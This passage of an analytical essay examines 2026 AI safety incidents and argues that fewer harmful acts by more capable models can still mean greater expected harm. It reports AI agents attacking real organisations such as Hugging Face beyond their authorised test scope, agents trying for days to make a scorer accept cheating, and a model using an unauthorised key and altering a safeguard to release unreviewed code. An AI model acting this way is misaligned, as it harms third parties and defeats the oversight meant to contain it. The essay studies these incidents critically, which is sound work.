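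Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it believed there was nobody to harm, it was not indifferent to real victims. AISI had not settled this question when OpenAI published the results. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Sol attacked off-limits systems and Astra never did, but this does not settle the question in Astra's favour. OpenAI placed the forbidden target inside the test equipment, while AISI placed it among other people's software, so Astra may have learned not to cheat on tests without learning to avoid attacking other people's systems.

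### Attacks on real organisations

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

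METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary with the same title, the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheating.

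This motive counts against malice, since damaging Hugging Face would not have raised anyone's score. It fits indifference, because the agents used a real company to learn about their test. But we would need to know whether they understood that the company was real, and whether they would have stopped if the attack had threatened something more serious. About 500 agents did not take part, but we can't tell from that number alone whether they objected, never heard of the plan or were busy with something else.

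Some of the incidents at Anthropic look more like ignorance than indifference. In four of them, Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed what it was told had reason to think nobody could get hurt. A careful person might still have stopped on finding signs of a real company, though it is harder to judge how clear those signs were.

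AISI caused an incident of its own that month. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people and organisations during a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but OpenAI says they were authorised to attack only the simulated networks. The totals are a poor measure of which model behaves worse, because the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and one persistent run can add many to the count.

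These incidents also cannot show that models behave worse as they become more capable. Companies and institutes give their strongest models the longest and hardest hacking tests, and a weaker model may never get far enough to reach a real company. Notorious scientists are a biased sample for much the same reason. A fair comparison would require records of how often models at each level of ability had a chance to do harm and did not.

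The incidents do show that good results before release are not enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, emerged only when the company's own staff began using it. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in short tests. Tests may therefore miss the work in which a very capable model can do the most damage.

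### Fewer harmful acts, greater harm

A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. The expected harm of a run is the chance of a harmful act multiplied by the average harm that such an act does. Suppose an older model does something harmful in 2 per cent of runs, and each act causes 1 unit of harm. A newer model does so in only 1 per cent of runs, but it is so much more capable that each act causes 10 units. The expected harm per run is then

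0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the older model, and

0.01 × 10 = 0.10 for the newer one.

Harmful acts have become half as common, but expected harm per run has risen fivefold. To keep expected harm at its earlier level, the newer model would have to misbehave in no more than 0.2 per cent of runs. If people also use it three times as much because it is so useful, total expected harm rises fifteenfold.

In the coding simulation, Sol received serious flags 2.1 times as often as Astra. By the same arithmetic, expected harm would still have risen with Astra if each of its serious acts did more than 2.1 times as much damage as each of Sol's. In the office simulation, the threshold is about 5.5 times.

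The harm a hacking model could do has clearly grown. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra took control of the network in all 11 completed runs, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12, and Sol never did. The attack had become fairly cheap within two generations, with a median cost of $429 for Astra and $168 for its successor, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

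AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside than intended. Real organisations with good defences would be harder to break into. The released models also have safeguards, and expected harm depends on what gets past them. These points lower the estimate of expected harm for every model, but they don't remove the difference between a model that can take over such a network and one that can't.

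Greater ability should reduce accidents while making deliberate attacks more damaging. A less capable assistant may, for example, delete the wrong files because it has misunderstood a request. In the office simulation, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9 per cent of the relevant cases and Astra took none. Whether a more capable model is safer overall depends partly on how much its users employ it for ordinary office tasks and how much for breaking into computer systems.

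No one can calculate the balance from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI rates an act as severity level 3 if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. Astra's level 3 acts included reading a company's internal messages with a key it was not authorised to use and altering a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. Either act could do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on the messages and the code, but each counts as one flag.
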